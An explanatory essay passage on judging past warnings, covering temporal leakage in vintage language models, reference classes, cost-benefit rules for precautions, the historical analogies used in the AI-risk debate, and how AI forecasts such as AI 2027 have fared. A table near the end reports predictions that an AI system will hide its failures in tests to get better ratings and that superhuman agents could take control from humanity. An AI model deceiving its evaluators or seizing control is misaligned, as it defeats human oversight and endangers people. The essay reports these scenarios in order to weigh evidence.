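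Human coders who look up a past warning may also learn how it turned out, even if they filter their search by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Later information got through so often that, according to the paper, such searches are unfit for testing forecasts after the event.

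### Models made from old text

Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. For recent warnings, *DatedGPT* (2026) offers twelve small models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024.

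Outcomes can leak into these models as well. An early version of talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the larger version learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that modern documents can be misdated and old books may have new introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date a journal by the year its first volume appeared. Later volumes passed the filter, so the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

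Luo and colleagues measured the leaks by asking several such models about 1,744 historical events. The table gives the results for the versions trained to answer questions. A strict pass required the correct year and some accurate detail, and a relaxed pass required only the detail.

| Model | Events before the cut-off: strict | Events before the cut-off: relaxed | Events after the cut-off: relaxed |
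|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913), larger training set for answering questions | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The leaks are rare, but TypewriterLM could date and describe only one event in 16 from before its cut-off, so it can't stand in for a well-informed reader of 1913. A low leakage rate is also less impressive in a model that can't recall much of its training text. Even a single leak can matter a great deal. Talkie has leaks about the Second World War, so it can't be relied on to judge Baldwin's warning about bombers without hindsight, even though its cut-off is two years before his speech.

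Later attitudes can also leak into a model meant to reflect an earlier period. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude, to grade talkie's answers during training, and accept that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting the answers in TypewriterLM's training examples to words from old documents, but say that later social values would be hard to detect. Those values could affect how a model judged a warning about women cycling, for example.

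A model can also seem to have foresight when it has neither foresight nor leaked knowledge of the outcome. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models that could not have known the answers still scored up to 0.64, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, because they had general expectations about dates and eras. The paper therefore recommends comparing a model that may know the outcome with models that cannot, on the same questions, rather than with chance. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) also uses forecasts that people made at the time to measure how hard each question was, so that a correct answer to an easy question is not mistaken for a leak.

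Luo and colleagues suggest studying how such models react to "future" events, but nobody seems to have used one to rate old warnings yet. A sensible first trial would have a model and human coders both rate obscure warnings, because the coders can also be kept ignorant of how those turned out. If the two sets of ratings agreed, researchers would have some reason to trust the model on famous cases.

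### Choosing a reference class

To judge a new warning by a count of past ones, people have to decide which past warnings are comparable, a set called the reference class. A broad class such as "all warnings about technology" has many cases, but most are unlike the new one. Cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but there are often so few that the share that proved correct is mostly luck.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that the fact that something is a technology cannot raise its estimated risk far above the historical rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by the study's definition. The study looks instead for features that a new development shares with the causes of past catastrophes. Those causes often worked together. The worst epidemics struck populations that famine had already weakened, and both epidemics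 and famines often followed changes in climate or political turmoil.

Suppose the makers of a new pesticide warn that it will injure farm workers. This warning belongs to several classes. The table below uses invented figures to break down the 36 resolved warnings from the earlier example. The last column shows how large a loss must be, as a multiple of the cost of preventing it, for a fully effective precaution to be worthwhile on average.

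| Reference class | Vindicated | Share | Loss needed to justify a precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved warnings | 12 of 36 | 33% | 3 times the cost |
| Warnings about chemicals | 4 of 16 | 25% | 4 times the cost |
| Warnings from the makers of a product | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1.7 times the cost |

Protective clothing that would prevent losses worth ten times its cost is worth buying whichever class is right, but if it would prevent losses worth only twice its cost, the answer depends on the class. Anyone who answers confidently in the second case is expressing confidence in their choice of class. To test whether a conclusion is robust, one can repeat the calculation with every class that a reasonable opponent might propose and see whether the decision changes.

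The 60% is uncertain because it comes from only five cases, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 88%. One remedy is to pull the narrow rate towards the broad one. If researchers give the overall rate of one in three the weight of six extra cases, they add two vindicated warnings to the three and six cases to the five, which gives 5 ÷ 11, or 45%. The weight of six is a judgment, so it also belongs in the rules that researchers publish in advance. The six added cases would matter less as the number of makers' warnings grew.

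When no class fits well, the researcher can report the range of rates across the classes and look for direct evidence about the hazard, such as an animal test or measurements of how much pesticide reaches workers' skin. A few good measurements could be more informative than any of the three rates.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

The last column of that table applies a general rule:

probability of the harm × loss averted > cost of the precaution

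At 8.3%, as in the earlier example with many false alarms, the loss averted must exceed 12 times the cost. If a precaution prevents only half of the damage, the total loss at stake must exceed 24 times the cost.

The probability in this rule is the chance of harm if nobody acts. A predictive value from a record in which people acted on many of the warnings will therefore be too low, which is one reason to keep heeded warnings separate. For the 60 warnings, the four shares run from 20% to 47%. At 20%, the harm a precaution would avert must be more than five times its cost, and at 47%, just over twice its cost. A precaution that would avert harm worth ten times its cost passes at all four shares, so it is worth taking however the heeded warnings are classified.

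Listeners can also investigate a warning before deciding whether to act, which may be worthwhile even when the warning does not justify an expensive precaution. Suppose the chance of harm is 8.3%, the loss would be $10 million, and a full precaution costs $1 million. The expected loss is about $830,000, so the precaution is not worth its cost. Now suppose a $100,000 test would show for certain whether the danger is real. The owner would pay for the precaution only if the test found a danger, and would save $9 million (the loss minus the cost of the precaution) in 8.3% of cases. The average saving would be about $750,000, well above the cost of the test. Real tests make mistakes and take time, so the gain would be smaller.

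### Objections to the rule

One objection is that people underestimate the harm done by needless precautions. Hansen and Tickner write that the US response to the 1976 swine flu scare led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. Under the rule, such harms should count against a precaution, along with the money spent on it. So should the benefits that people miss, such as cures from a medicine that a regulator blocks. These are easy to overlook because patients who would have recovered do not know it.

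Hansen and Tickner think the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They found few needless regulations compared with many cases of governments acting too late, and they argue that well-designed precautions can also encourage useful inventions. Their point about invention is fair, since a ban on one chemical gives companies a reason to find a safer one. Their comparison of numbers is weaker, because neither their 88 cases nor the collected examples of ignored warnings came from a full record. Even if mistakes are rare, they can be expensive, so the rule has to account for how much they cost as well as how many there are.

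Another objection is that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Including this loss can change whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a $1 million precaution would avert a $20 million loss, again with an 8.3% chance of harm. The expected benefit is about $1.7 million, which exceeds the cost of the precaution. But there is a 91.7% chance that the warning is a false alarm. If a false alarm made people five percentage points less likely to respond to a later warning, and their response would be worth $20 million, the expected loss would be about $900,000. This would bring the total cost to $1.9 million, more than the expected benefit.

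Ignoring a true warning also damages trust, but in the officials who ignored it, so a full calculation would include both effects. A warner who gave only an 8% chance should lose less trust when nothing happens. But Rode and Fischbeck's findings suggest that warners who mention uncertainty get less attention. They also argue that climate scientists who try to appear unanimous make the danger seem more serious but can undermine their own credibility.

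The hardest objection to the rule concerns tiny probabilities of vast losses. If someone claims a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 quadrillion, the expected loss is $10 million, and under the rule it is worth spending almost that much to prevent it. The same person could justify any expense by imagining a large enough loss. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging.

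A record of past warnings can't measure such small probabilities. Even if 60 resolved warnings had all been false alarms, we could conclude only that the share of such warnings that come true is probably below about 5%. The record couldn't distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a billion, although the recommended spending would be a million times higher for the first. The estimate then rests entirely on the warner's reasoning, and a small flaw in that reasoning could matter more than the number it produced. The precaution might also carry its own tiny chance of a vast loss. Without evidence about which chance is larger, the rule gives no reason to act.

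Ignoring every small probability would be a mistake too. A country that faced 1,000 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Many householders also reasonably pay more than their expected loss for fire insurance, to avoid ruin. The rule is safest when evidence about the particular hazard supports the probability and the decision would be the same if that probability were several times lower.

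The objection also applies to fewer warnings than people sometimes suppose. It does not apply to a warner who gives a 5% or 10% chance of an enormous loss, because those probabilities are not tiny. Critics of such a warning have to show that the estimate is too high, that the precaution costs too much, or that it would not work.

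## Do the historical arguments in the AI risk debate hold up?

People who argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe often appeal to the history of other technologies. Sceptics cite fears that came to nothing, such as those about novels and railways, while people who take the risk seriously point to eminent scientists who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. Nobody has a complete record of either kind of mistake, so both sides choose which cases to cite.

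### The argument from past panics

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, summed up the sceptics' argument at a New York Times DealBook event when she said that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared fears about AI with earlier fears about video games and bicycles (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

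Grady and Castro (2023) give a much fuller version in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. They describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages. At first few people know about a technology and few fear it. Alarm then spreads, fades as people use the technology and see its benefits, and finally gives way to alarm about something newer. They trace this cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. The British home secretary Herbert Samuel said in 1916 that demoralising films were largely responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932 he told Parliament that there would probably be more crime if the cinema had never existed.

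At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. New technologies cause alarm whether or not they are dangerous.
2. The same groups spread the alarm each time: elites who dislike wider access, industries that fear competition, campaigners who need funding and journalists who need readers.
3. These groups are now spreading alarm about generative AI, which produces text, images and music.
4. The alarm is therefore poor evidence of danger, and governments should not pass laws aimed at generative AI until it has faded.

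Grady and Castro's argument is better than a list of false alarms because it explains why people become alarmed about harmless technologies. Suppose 5% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and people become alarmed about 90% of the dangerous ones. If they also become alarmed about 90% of the harmless ones, the alarm provides no information, and a technology that causes it still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If they become alarmed about only 30% of the harmless ones, that chance rises to about 14%. Even if Grady and Castro are right about the alarm, their argument only brings the estimate back to 5%, not to zero. The 5% has to come from other evidence, such as how the technology works.

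Grady and Castro accept that many people had legitimate concerns about earlier technologies, and that some harms failed to appear because society and markets adapted. In their own examples, complaints were sometimes part of this adaptation. The American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings in 1942, and lifted the ban in return for royalties. This weakens the case for waiting until the fears have passed, which could also take decades. By Grady and Castro's dates, alarm about printed books took hold around 1817 and subsided only in the early 20th century. Alarm about recorded sound lasted from about 1908 until after the recording ban.

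All three cases are creative media, and most of the feared harms were to morals, taste or jobs. The cycle also has only one ending, in which the apocalypse never arrives. A technology that people were right to fear would look the same as a harmless one during the second stage, when a government has to decide what to do, but it would never reach the fourth.

Grady and Castro are more convincing when they correct other people's history. Newspapers accused bicycles of driving people insane and causing bodily ailments, so the technology critic Tristan Harris was wrong to claim that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. Harris made the claim to suggest that social media was a new kind of threat, but his error doesn't show whether social media is harmful.

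### Yann LeCun's examples

Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta and shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared fears about AI with several earlier fears. According to *The doomers were right*, he once used fears about coffee. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he mentioned the Catholic Church's fear that the printing press would cost it control of doctrine, and the belief that train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 km/h. He said people had made such claims about every technological or cultural change.

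The printing press is an awkward example because the Church correctly predicted that it would lose control of doctrine. It did so in much of Europe, partly because Protestants printed their pamphlets by the thousand, though most people today do not regard that as a disaster.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that LeCun's examples are all technologies that turned out to be safe enough to keep. Airships, some pesticides and some food additives did not, so they never appear on such lists. His examples therefore show only that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that later prove safe. To apply this to AI, LeCun would first have to show that AI will prove safe, which is the point in dispute.

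LeCun made a different argument in a pre-debate interview published by The Hub (2023). He said that making AI safe is an ordinary engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. Nobody in 1930 could have said how to do that, because nobody had built a turbojet, but engineers later made them very reliable. He added that people abandon technologies that can't be made safe, and gave the example of Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket.

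This argument can be made even if earlier fears were reasonable. It accepts that powerful machines can be dangerous and predicts that their makers will solve the problem or stop. But its examples are again chosen by outcome, and leave out leaded petrol and tobacco, which companies sold for decades while the products harmed people. Orion is also weak evidence that engineers will stop voluntarily, because the craft would have flown by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

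The turbojet comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from failures. Designers can study an engine that breaks up on a test stand, and investigators can examine the wreckage of a crash. LeCun expects the same of AI because he thinks it will improve gradually, in computers that people can switch off. Those who fear extinction doubt that the first serious failure would leave anyone able to correct it. The analogy cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes the gradual development that they dispute.

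LeCun also told The Hub that the language models of the time would be "intrinsically unsafe" if making them larger were enough to bring them to human-level intelligence. He did not believe it would be, and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. His confidence therefore rests partly on the history of jet engines and partly on a forecast of what will happen by 2028.

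In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive." His reason, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. If he is right about the students, their distress is a harm caused by the warnings, and it would be hard to justify if the warnings were false. But a true warning could cause the same distress, so the distress is not evidence that the warnings are false.

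### Did experts fear trains, electricity and the collider?

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum took Guo's remark literally and looked for credible people who had expected a past technology to end the world.

Trains caused a false alarm among experts. Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain, and that many passengers might have a hidden "railway madness" that could break out in violence at any moment. Newspapers spread the fear, and by-laws required insane people to travel in a separate carriage. But the writer found nobody who had plausibly explained how trains could wipe out humanity.

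Some fears about electricity were justified. After a series of fatal accidents, New Yorkers demanded that lighting companies bury their overhead wires. In one accident, a telegraph line that should have carried only a low voltage killed a lineman, John Feeks. Other warnings served a business interest. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned against his rivals' alternating current and arranged public electrocutions of animals to show how dangerous it was. He also seems to have believed what he said. Again, the writer found no prediction of the end of the world.

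Some members of the public did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause human extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii who had minored in physics and worked in nuclear medicine sued to stop it, claiming that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, which built the collider, published a statement explaining why it was safe, and leading physicists agreed.

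These results are good evidence against Guo's statement as she worded it, but weaker evidence about the history of technology as a whole. The writer, who worries about AI risk, was confident of the outcome before checking and said afterwards that it largely matched their expectations. They searched for fears about electricity using Google and a long exchange with the chatbot Claude, which could easily have missed a prediction in an old journal or sermon. The writer also admits that the choice of technologies was not exhaustive.

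A sceptic could also drop the phrase "the end of the world" and keep the rest of the argument. Railway madness shows that doctors, newspapers and lawmakers can agree on a danger that does not exist. That is a reason to examine expert alarm about AI, including alarm about extinction, but not to assume the alarm is false. The doctors' theory about jolted brains is not evidence about how an AI system would behave.

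### Scott Alexander and the fear of coffee

Scott Alexander responded to the coffee comparison in a 2024 essay. He wrote that some past fears came to nothing but others came true, so a sceptic has to explain why AI resembles the first group. He also tried to find a more reasonable argument behind the comparison. People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite failed warnings about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or they might mean that the world has never ended, but many of the warnings they cite were about smaller harms.

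Alexander thought the examples might be meant to remind readers of a general rule, that people often panic over nothing. But people also ignore real dangers, and he gave tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin as examples. To use the rule, a sceptic would have to show that needless panic is more common than neglect of real dangers. Alexander described the prospect of proving this as "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'", but admitted that requiring such proof would rule out most public argument.

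Alexander then found that he had accepted the same reasoning when it came from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI risk, often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had considered this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent machines were impossible. But one physicist's mistake is no better evidence about AI than one mistaken fear of coffee. Alexander wrote that the story is at most an argument against complete certainty, which few people have. Scientists have also been right to call some machines impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

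Alexander's doubts about a general count are partly justified. Nobody has made one for technology, although the studies of famine forecasts and drug warnings show that it is possible where an organisation keeps records. But the comparison he asks for would not settle the matter. His examples of neglect are mainly dangers that too few people worried about. They show that societies can miss a real danger, which concerns the hit rate (the share of real dangers that drew warnings). The sceptic's claim that most alarms are false is about predictive value (the share of warnings that prove right). Even if there were as many neglected dangers as needless panics, 99% of panics could still be needless.

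One of Alexander's readers suggested a better version of the sceptics' rule, that most threats come to nothing when the people describing them gain from being believed. This resembles Grady and Castro's point about campaigners and journalists. It is sensible advice for dealing with a salesman who frightens a customer and then offers a remedy, but it is harder to apply to AI, because people on both sides can gain from being believed. Campaigners can raise money from fear, and companies that sell AI can profit from reassurance. Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products seem powerful. If all these motives count against a speaker, the rule excludes most of the people in the debate, and readers have to judge the claims on the evidence.

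### Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright

Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky also use the Rutherford story, along with stories about the physicist Enrico Fermi and the aeroplane pioneer Wilbur Wright. In *The Precipice*, Ord draws the modest conclusion that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to doubt that it will arrive, "but not to bet our lives against it". Michael Aird agrees with this conclusion, but in *Failures in technology forecasting?* he checks the stories and finds them less clear than they seem, with many of his doubts coming from Ord's own footnotes.

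In 1933 Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and Ord writes that Szilard discovered the chain reaction "the very next morning". Ord adds in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do it. Historians disagree about when Szilard made the discovery and how much he had worked out. Rutherford may even have been trying to hide what he saw as a possible weapon, in which case his remark was not a mistaken forecast.

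Aird thought Rutherford's error was less surprising because his dismissal had led to Szilard's discovery. A commenter replied that this made technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected that result. The commenter added that if experts' dismissals regularly prompted the inventions they dismissed, that would be more alarming than anything Ord had claimed. Aird partly conceded this point but doubted that it happens often.

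In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there, objected that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die. Within four years Fermi was running the first such reaction. Aird concludes that Fermi may have forecast well and communicated badly. Judging his forecasting fairly would require a full list of his forecasts.

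Commenters thought this was too generous. One argued that a badly worded forecast misleads the public as much as a mistaken one. If experts who compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars really mean a 10% chance, listeners cannot tell from their words how close the danger is. The commenter doubted that most of these experts would put the chance nearly that high. Commenters also argued that, even at 10%, Fermi had thought a chain reaction probably impossible only a few years before he produced one. He evidently lacked the information to settle the question, so the story still shows that new technology is hard to forecast.

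Aird replied that the difference matters because the remedies differ. If experts express themselves badly, one can ask them for a number, as somebody asked Fermi. If their judgement is poor, a number may make things worse by giving people a precise but wrong figure to rely on. Rabi's objection also matters in practice. A 10% chance of a great loss can justify an expensive precaution, so an official who heard only "remote" might wrongly have done nothing.

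Ord and Yudkowsky say that Wilbur Wright put powered flight 50 years away, two years before he achieved it. The evidence is a 1908 speech in Paris, in which Wright recalled saying this to his brother Orville in 1901. Aird suggests that Wright could have invented the remark, misremembered it or said it in a moment of frustration. Even if the remark is genuine, it was private, so it is weak evidence of what experts forecast publicly.

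A commenter objected that these are only possibilities and that Aird had no evidence against the story. Research on hindsight gives Wright's account some support, because people usually remember having been more confident than they were about things that later happened, whereas Wright remembered having been less confident. But a speaker also has a reason to make his success sound more surprising.

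Ord also mentions a "staggering list" of scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away. Yudkowsky links to such a list, which gives no sources. Aird looked up its first and last quotations. He found support for the first, but found the last only on other pages that repeated it without a source.

### Surprise at Hiroshima

Yudkowsky expects no unmistakable sign that human-level AI is close until somebody has built it. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which most people first heard of from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replies that the bomb was a secret wartime project, whereas leading AI companies worked fairly openly when he was writing in 2020. More people also knew about work on nuclear weapons than Yudkowsky implies. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones.

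Daniel Kokotajlo, who had commented on Aird's use of samples, answered that secrecy will matter when the most important advances happen, and that companies may well be secretive by then. If so, those advances could again surprise outsiders. Aird agreed that the comparison would then be more relevant. Like LeCun's turbojet comparison, it depends on an assumption about how AI will develop that historical evidence cannot establish.

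### What the stories of mistaken scientists support

Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all draw on the same few cases, and he thinks they probably took them from one another or from a common source. But he also treats their use of such doubtful examples as weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find, since all three are well read. One commenter warned that this kind of argument lets a critic nearly always find a reason not to count a mistaken forecast, because most forecasts by 20th-century experts have flaws of some kind. The same rules would have to apply to successful forecasts, or experts would get credit for vague successes but no blame for vague failures.

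As Aird says, his criticisms weaken these cases without making them worthless. The cases still support Ord's modest conclusion, as well as Aird's argument that hand-picked failures cannot show how often experts are wrong. But they are not evidence about whether AI would harm people, because Rutherford, Fermi and Wright were talking about whether a technology would work and how soon. Even a perfect case would show only that powerful AI could arrive when experts think it is far off.

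If eminent scientists are poor judges of what a new technology will do, that applies to those who warn about AI as well as to those who dismiss it. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay that tries to weigh both sides, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 50%. Someone who cites Rutherford against LeCun cannot treat Hinton's figure as reliable just because Hinton is eminent. Ord's version of the argument avoids this problem because he asks people only to be less sure of safety, and even a small chance of harm may justify a precaution.

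### Which past cases resemble AI?

The two sides disagree mainly about which reference class AI belongs to. The table lists three classes that people use in the debate and a fourth that some sceptics suggest.

| Reference class | What its record seems to show | What its users have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| All fears of new technology | Many false alarms and some vindicated warnings, in unknown proportions | That fears about AI rest on no better evidence than the others, and that the listed cases are typical |
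| Dangers described by a technology's own builders | A few cases, with mixed outcomes | That builders know more than critics and do not gain from alarm, and that builders who disagree count too |
| Scientific warnings of human extinction | Hardly any cases, and none that anyone could have confirmed | That nobody drew the class to fit AI, and that so few cases show anything |
| Apocalyptic movements | No prophecy of the end of the world has come true | That the warnings come from the group's psychology instead of from evidence |

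The broadest class of past fears favours the sceptics, because so many of those fears now seem silly. A reader commenting on an essay in Human Progress argues that every major improvement in human welfare came from doing something that earlier generations feared, and concludes that people who think AI too dangerous to develop have to prove it. But this argument looks only at improvements, so it leaves out feared changes that did harm. Who has to prove their case is also a separate question from how large the risk is. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, although most people do not assume that every new medicine is poisonous.

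People who worry about AI often prefer the second class, because some of the best-known warnings come from people who helped create the technology. Max Tegmark, a physicist who argued against LeCun in the Toronto debate, told The Hub that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had predicted in 1951 that people would eventually lose control to machines. Builders know the technology and have a professional interest in its success, so their warnings are more credible than complaints about printing from monks who copied books by hand.

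Warnings from people who helped develop a technology have turned out in different ways. Alexander Fleming was right that misuse of penicillin would produce resistant microbes. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species heeded a warning about their work, agreeing to pause some experiments in 1974 and resuming them the next year under containment rules. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. These three cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often such warnings prove right. The atomic bomb case does show that a warning can be worth investigating even when it turns out to be wrong.

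The class also depends on who counts as a builder. Edison built electrical systems, but he warned about a competitor's. LeCun is as much a builder of modern AI as Hinton, and he rejects Hinton's warning. Listing only the builders who warned, and not those who disagreed, creates the same selection bias as listing Cassandras without the experts who were mistaken.

*On AI Doom* argues for the third class. It grants that if every generation had made a well-reasoned case that the end was near, people would be right to discount the latest one, but it finds very few such cases. Serious scientific fears of human extinction began with nuclear weapons. Most experts do not expect climate change to wipe out humanity, and they did not fear the collider. The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons have caused a lasting fear of extinction among experts comparable to the fear about AI. It argues that this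 precedent offers little reassurance, because the world came close to nuclear war even though diplomats worked hard to prevent it.

This answers the claim that experts always predict the end of the world, but it leaves almost no record to learn from. The essay's list is short and informal, and it omits self-copying nanomachines, whose best-known theorist took the danger seriously. Adding them would give the sceptics another case. A few more cases would not help either side much. If three such warnings had all proved false, the true share of false warnings could still be as low as about 37%, at 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, the lower limit would be about 74%.

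François Chollet, an AI researcher, compared people who expect AI to destroy humanity to members of an apocalyptic cult, according to The Decoder. He was responding to messages from an online group that campaigns to pause AI, whose members described months of grief and trouble sleeping. Grouping the warnings with cult prophecies makes them look almost certain to be false. The comparison may describe some believers accurately, but frightened people can gather around a sound argument as well as a bad one. A critic would have to find the mistake in Hinton's or Turing's reasoning to justify grouping it with the prophecies, and the comparison would then add nothing.

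The past cases also differ in how people found out whether the fear was justified. Years of train travel showed that it did not drive passengers mad. Physicists settled the fear about the atmosphere with calculations before the first bomb test, and CERN could point to well-established physics before it switched on the collider. Biologists tested their fears about DNA gradually, under containment. The writer who checked the collider story looked for a similar expert consensus that AI would be safe and found none. LeCun said in 2023 that nobody could yet show how to make human-level AI safe, because nobody had invented it. If he is right, nobody can yet do for AI the kind of calculation that reassured the Manhattan Project's physicists. Waiting for experience, as with trains, would then be reasonable only if people could survive the first serious accident.

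## Have warnings about AI itself come true so far?

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check against events. They are of four kinds: that AI will improve quickly, that AI systems will do things nobody authorised, that people will misuse them, and that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, includes all four. The table gives one example of each. The revenue figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts.

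| Kind of warning | A claim in *AI 2027* | Can anyone score it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The leading company's annualised revenue will reach $18 billion in 2025 | Yes: OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| Unsanctioned behaviour | A system will hide its failures in staged tests to get better ratings | Partly: tests can catch a system lying but cannot prove it honest |
| Misuse | A system could give terrorists substantial help with designing bioweapons | Partly: researchers can measure the help, but no such attack has tested the warning |
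| Catastrophe | Superhuman agents will be able to take control from humanity | No |

A correct forecast of one kind gives only limited support to a warning of another kind. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that AI will far surpass people within ten years, a 20% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. The overall chance of extinction is 5%, and it rises to 10% if AI does surpass people. For a second reader who puts loss of control at 0.1% but shares the other estimates, the chance of extinction would rise from 0.025% to 0.05%. The two readers' estimates of extinction would still differ by a factor of 200, even though they agree about how fast AI advanced.

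### How fast has AI progressed?

The fairest test of expert opinion on the speed of AI progress began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. The institute had fixed the questions in advance, so nobody could choose them to suit the answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

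| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The four results are not independent, because they all depended on the same advances in language models. The forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

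The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but accuracy on the resolved questions was barely correlated with how worried people were about the long term. With only 38 questions, this is a weak test, but it doesn't support the claim that being right about recent progress makes someone's estimate of extinction more credible.

#### Grading "AI 2027"

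*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress overall than occurred. It forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual increase, to 74.5%, was about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, but OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation by October instead of June. Averaging across categories, the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast, put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

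Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but the authors used a lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they did not want that subject to dominate. The choice of baseline also affects the grade for the length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Progress was at 104% of the pace implied by one version of the authors' model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. The 66% figure is the fairer grade because the graph is what readers saw.

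In August the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two figures are hard to compare, because the update left out older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out badly. The update lists public concern about AI, measured by a survey, as the largest error. In the scenario, China also combines its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

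Other graders have reached broadly favourable verdicts, though these depend on what they count. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a post from April 2026, sorts 53 predictions from the scenario into 14 confirmed, three ahead of schedule, ten on track, four behind, 13 "emerging" and nine not yet testable. It reports that 51% are confirmed, ahead or on track, though a prediction "on track" for 2027 can still fail. Counting only confirmed predictions would give 26%, and excluding the emerging and untestable ones from the total would give 87%.

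#### Other forecasts of speed

Kokotajlo published a forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", except that the United States restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, earlier than he had predicted. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo graded his 2021 forecast himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

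People remember that essay partly because it did well. *2025 in AI predictions* includes forecasts that did badly. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI, by his own definition, by the end of that year. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None of this happened, although one miss at 60% confidence is not much of a mistake. These were hopes more than warnings, but they show that many people who expected rapid progress expected too much.

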